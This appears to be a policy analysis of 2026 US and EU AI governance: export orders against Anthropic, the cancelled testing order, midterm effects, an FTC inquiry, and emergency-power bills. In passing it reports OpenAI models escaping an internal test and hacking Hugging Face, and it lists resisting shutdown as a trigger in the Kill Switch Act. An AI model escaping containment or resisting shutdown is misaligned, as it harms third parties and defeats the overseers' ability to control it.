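A developer that agrees to an American request may break the EU's AI Act, which applies to models on the European market wherever their makers are based. The strictest duties cover general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure as in Anthropic's proposal. Developers must test these models, protect them from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one.

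| What Washington might want | Would it conflict with the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Never offer a new model in Europe | No, because the act does not oblige a company to sell there |
| Let American agencies test a model before European ones | Usually not, unless the Commission has demanded access |
| Keep a serious incident secret while agencies respond | Yes, because the developer must report it to European authorities without undue delay |
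| Bar all foreigners from a model already on sale in Europe | Possibly, because Commission staff who need to evaluate the model are foreigners too |

A domestic-first request about access is therefore fairly easy to reconcile with European law, as long as the company keeps the whole model out of Europe. Requests for secrecy are harder to reconcile. Anthropic promised in June to show American officials its threat reports before publishing them. It can keep that promise and still report an incident to Brussels, unless the officials ask it to tell nobody else while they investigate.

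If the United States and the EU issued conflicting orders, an American developer would probably obey the United States. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, which took in $33.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 3% of the year's turnover would be more than $1 billion. But wilful violations of American export law carry up to 20 years in prison for individuals, and Anthropic's executives live in the United States. Refusing an informal American request carries no such penalty, and a company that complied with one could not tell the European Commission that American law had left it no choice.

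## How politics changed what the government asked for in 2026

The risk of refusing a US government request depends on which officials are behind it, and in 2026 the relative influence of those officials kept shifting. On 21 May President Trump called off an executive order on voluntary testing because he thought it might hold American companies back. On 12 June his commerce secretary cut off all foreigners' access to Anthropic's two newest models. To predict the next request, a company had to follow arguments among the president's advisers as well as the law.

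### The split inside the administration

The administration at first opposed almost any oversight of AI. In a Paris speech in early 2025, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and argued that the countries that built AI would come out ahead. Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April 2026, made some officials reconsider. By early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, White House staff had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans to vet new models before release.

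The officials who wanted some kind of review disagreed about how strong it should be. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers" (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led much of the response to Mythos, reportedly wanted a voluntary system. David Sacks, who had stepped down as the president's AI adviser in March but still had influence with him, came to oppose even a voluntary system.

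The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies also competed to run the tests, with Commerce wanting to keep its own testers at CAISI in charge. Both had a reasonable claim. CAISI already had agreements with developers, but Kahn notes that its experts did not necessarily have access to classified information or the security agencies' knowledge of advanced hacking. The order Trump eventually signed in June gave roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department, so a developer could satisfy one of them and still have trouble with another.

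### The signing that Trump called off

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch the president sign the order on Thursday 21 May. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on planes to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes an official who said that Sacks had called the president that morning "unbeknownst to anybody" and derailed the order.

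Sacks had attended official briefings that week and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose the plan. According to a Politico story that Kahn cites, he then told Trump that voluntary vetting would in effect be a licensing system and would slow releases. He also feared that a future administration could easily make it mandatory.

Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke to Trump in the same few hours, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Both competed with Anthropic and OpenAI, which had indicated support for the order. The lobbying therefore came from one part of the industry, and Anthropic's rivals may have seen a rule that Anthropic could accept as an unwelcome precedent.

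The phone calls probably succeeded because Trump already disliked the idea. One of Axios' sources said that Trump "just hates regulation". Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and that it "could have been a blocker" (Insurance Journal, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*, 2026).

He signed a revised version 12 days later. The most visible change, which Sacks's objections had brought about, shortened developers' wait by cutting the government's head start on trusted partners from 90 days to 30. Frazier and Rozenshtein found that the clause ruling out mandatory licensing had appeared in the same words in the leaked May draft, so it was not a concession to Sacks. The revision kept the system he objected to and did not address the concern about a future administration.

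The shorter period also mattered to allies. In May, a source had asked Axios whether a company that gave the US government a model for 90 days could share it with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests. The signed order did not address this, and officials raised the issue again in September, when they asked OpenAI and Anthropic to make British testers wait.

Frazier and Rozenshtein warned on 26 May that without a settled process, the White House would respond to the next AI threat with whatever it could put together under pressure, which they called "a recipe for overreach". The export order against Anthropic came 17 days later. Trump had signed the testing order by then, but the agencies had not had time to build anything under it, so it is unclear whether a working process would have prevented the shutdown. Still, stopping or weakening a voluntary review did not protect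 companies from a harsher power. Sacks, who had warned against de facto licensing in May, publicly defended the export order in June.

### From "hoax" to guardrails

In July, two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face. On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, citing that attack and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that weekend.

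Trump replied on the Monday in a series of posts. He wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks had been making a related argument about a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

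In these posts, Trump rejected general rules for AI while keeping the freedom to intervene in particular cases. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. In the same month, the national cyber director's office made its request about the British testers, so developers could not rely on the word "hoax" as a promise that the government would leave them alone.

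By the end of September, Trump had signed the voluntary accord on safety controls with six technology executives. On Sunday 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, whose stated purpose was to lead America's push for AI dominance. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) points out that he did not specify what powers it would have or what oversight it would carry out.

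Trump's tone softened further in November. Early that month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

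The November remarks fit his actions since May better than the September posts do. He accepted voluntary testing and company promises and let officials restrict individual models, but he resisted binding rules that would apply to every developer and also limit his officials. Between September and November, he mostly changed how seriously he spoke about the risks.

### Voters, data centres and the midterms

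Trump's own supporters disagreed with him about regulation. Days before the cancelled signing, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies urged him to require that the government test and approve powerful models before release. A poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, found that 79% favoured government safety testing before release and 87% supported a power to block models that threaten national security.

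Asking about models that threaten national security encourages people to say yes, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. The poll is still useful evidence that a Republican president could restrict a model without losing much support from his own voters. It isn't evidence that those voters wanted Americans served before foreigners, since neither question was about foreign users.

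Opposition to data centres had clearer effects. In November, voters passed more than 30 local and state measures to restrict them, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. If so, computing power would become scarcer, and officials would have more reason to ask that American agencies and firms get it first. Developers might instead build more abroad, which would make them more dependent on foreign governments and on American export licences for the chips.

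On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to Associated Press figures reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Hashim argues that AI did not decide the election but that the result makes strong AI legislation much more likely. He expects Congress to pass a bill in the first few months of 2027 that requires testing and approval for the most powerful models.

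That forecast looks optimistic. Revell (2026) stresses in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump keeps his veto. The morning after the vote, Hashim thought the Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. They would then need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, but 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans to override a veto. Hashim suggests Trump might sign a bill after such a defeat, but two weeks later Trump was still opposing "any form of robust regulation".

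Democrats also disagree among themselves. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) describes a progressive wing that wants to curb "super intelligence" and pause new data centres, while Scott Peters, a moderate from California, calls the debate so far "pretty devoid of fact".

From January, the new Democratic majority will chair the committees, set the hearings and be able to issue subpoenas, all without the president's signature. In August, five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand wrote to the administration to ask what legal authority it had for the June export order, which agencies decide that a model is a security risk, what recourse companies have, and how officials would avoid cutting off allied users (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). A subpoena would be harder for the administration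 to ignore than a letter from the minority party.

Subpoenas could make informal requests less attractive to officials. For example, a committee could demand OpenAI's emails about who chose the 20 or so organisations in its GPT-5.6 preview, and OpenAI would have much less reason than the White House to resist. A developer that quietly agrees to the next request will have to consider that it might have to explain this at a hearing.

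A Democratic Congress may object more to how the administration makes its requests than to their purpose of putting Americans first. Gillibrand complained in her letter that unpredictable restrictions were driving customers to Chinese models, an argument about American competitiveness. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had co-sponsored the bill to give American buyers priority for chips.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

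The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The inquiry had begun that summer, and the FTC reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC said people at other AI companies had also received such demands.

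The FTC was using its power over unfair and deceptive business practices, which does not let it make a company serve Americans first. But Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. A company facing such an inquiry has another reason to avoid a quarrel with the administration. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so he has a part in both the investigation and wider AI policy.

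No public evidence shows that officials have linked the inquiry to any request about access. OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, which is reason enough for the FTC, a consumer protection agency, to ask about safeguards. Democrats may press the agency to do more. Omer Tene, a lawyer whom Bracy quotes, expects Congress to examine what the FTC "chooses not to do" as well as what it does.

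### Two bills on emergency powers

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack on 21 July. Two days later, members of both parties introduced two House bills that would give the government explicit power to restrict dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) |
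| Who could restrict a model | The commerce secretary | The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| Grounds | An imminent risk that a model will materially contribute to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Events such as a model resisting shutdown, killing at least 10 people or causing $100 million in damage |
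| Largest fine for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as President Biden's 2023 order. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) sets out duties that grow with a developer's size. Large developers would publish a safety framework and have an independent auditor check every year that they follow it. The very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a government-licensed verifier to assess their models continuously. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

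The commerce secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

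Under these rules, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could still have shut down Fable 5 for 18 days in June 2026, but he would have had to explain why a jailbreak created an imminent catastrophic risk and what Anthropic had to do to end the order. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. But an official who cited a different danger, such as use by a foreign intelligence service, could probably still rely on export law, as Lutnick did.

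The Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems. Its sponsors say the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic, and that their bill would address such cases (Office of Rep. Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). But the bill might not have replaced export law in that case. The triggers that The Next Web lists mostly cover models that misbehave or have already caused great harm. Fable 5 had done neither, though a person had found a way around its safeguards.

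Neither bill would require developers to serve Americans first. An order under the FRONTIER Act could perhaps restrict a model to American users, but the commerce secretary would have to show how excluding foreigners reduced the catastrophic risk, which officials don't have to do when they make an informal request.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier safety reports, audits and incident reporting, which could make developers more willing to accept a federal emergency power. Hashim expects the new Congress to write a tougher bill that overrides fewer state laws.

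Both bills will expire if they have not become law when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to start again. House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### Which political conditions make companies comply?

Industry insiders most directly cite fear of retaliation. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) quotes an adviser who works with major developers as saying in June that they seemed to be "walking on eggshells". Companies worried that pressing the White House even for clarity could bring export controls. This helps explain why OpenAI accepted a short delay for GPT-5.6. But in February, Anthropic had refused to drop its two limits on military use, despite threats much more explicit than any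 OpenAI is known to have received.

Retaliation also makes companies look for protection. By late June, executives at frontier developers considered the administration's improvised restrictions more damaging than anything Biden had proposed, although the industry had donated heavily to Trump to avoid Biden's rules. They wanted a formal framework, and some wanted Congress to write it. A president who often threatens companies may therefore get quick concessions but later face a law that limits such threats.

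A security scare can persuade a company that a government request is right. In May, developers told Axios that they were cooperating partly to get defensive tools to the people who needed them, although they also wanted to avoid "more draconian steps". After the Hugging Face hack, Amodei and Altman argued for slowing down without pressure from the president, who was dismissing the danger at the time.

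Security concerns that other countries share are a good reason to delay a model for everyone, but a weaker reason to exclude foreigners, who also have hospitals and banks to defend. Officials applied these concerns unevenly, too. Kahn notes that GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, yet the government scrutinised the expansion of OpenAI's access programme less. Anthropic's poor relations with the administration may have mattered as much as its model's abilities.

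A divided government can be easier to refuse for companies whose executives can reach the president. The cancelled signing is an example, because executives who disliked the plan could appeal to him instead of the officials who had negotiated it. For other companies, a divided government can be harder to refuse, since one official's approval does not protect them from another. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 even though government testers had examined it before its release. Lutnick later wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve GPT-5.6, which gave OpenAI more people to satisfy.

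Critics of the improvised approach think a neutral process would win more cooperation. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that without a settled review, access comes through back channels on terms that change from case to case. Paul Lekas, whose trade group represents leading AI companies, told Politico there was "a real need for a formal process". Developers seem willing to help build one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the testing framework in July and sent edits, according to Gioino.

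But the administration did not publish the framework after announcing in early August that it was finished, so nobody has been able to test this claim. A process with published standards would probably make companies more willing to accept delays that officials could justify, and would help them refuse the rest. If the national cyber director's office had needed to give a security reason, "Because they're American companies" would not have justified putting American testers ahead of British ones.

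### What another administration could use

Sacks's warning in May about future administrations was partly right. The president who takes office in January 2029 could inherit classified tests, a threshold for covered models, and officials who have negotiated model releases. That president could not make the testing framework mandatory without a new statute. But agencies could refuse to buy from developers that don't take part, and the Commerce Department could again threaten export controls, since no judge has ruled on the June order.

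A later administration could use these tools for different purposes. Officials who wanted closer ties with allies could add British testers and Japanese banks to the list of trusted partners, and officials who disliked a developer could slow its approvals. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic's supply-chain designation survives, a future defence secretary could exclude a supplier over a contract term that the current secretary would accept.

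Congress could make some parts of the system more permanent. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill became law, a later president could not abolish CAISI by executive order, although Congress would still have to fund it. The FRONTIER Act's limits on emergency orders would bind presidents of either party, which may explain why members of both parties could support them without knowing who would hold the power next.

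Hashim expects developers to soften their opposition to regulation because they do not want to upset the new Congress and may face a Democratic president after the 2028 election.
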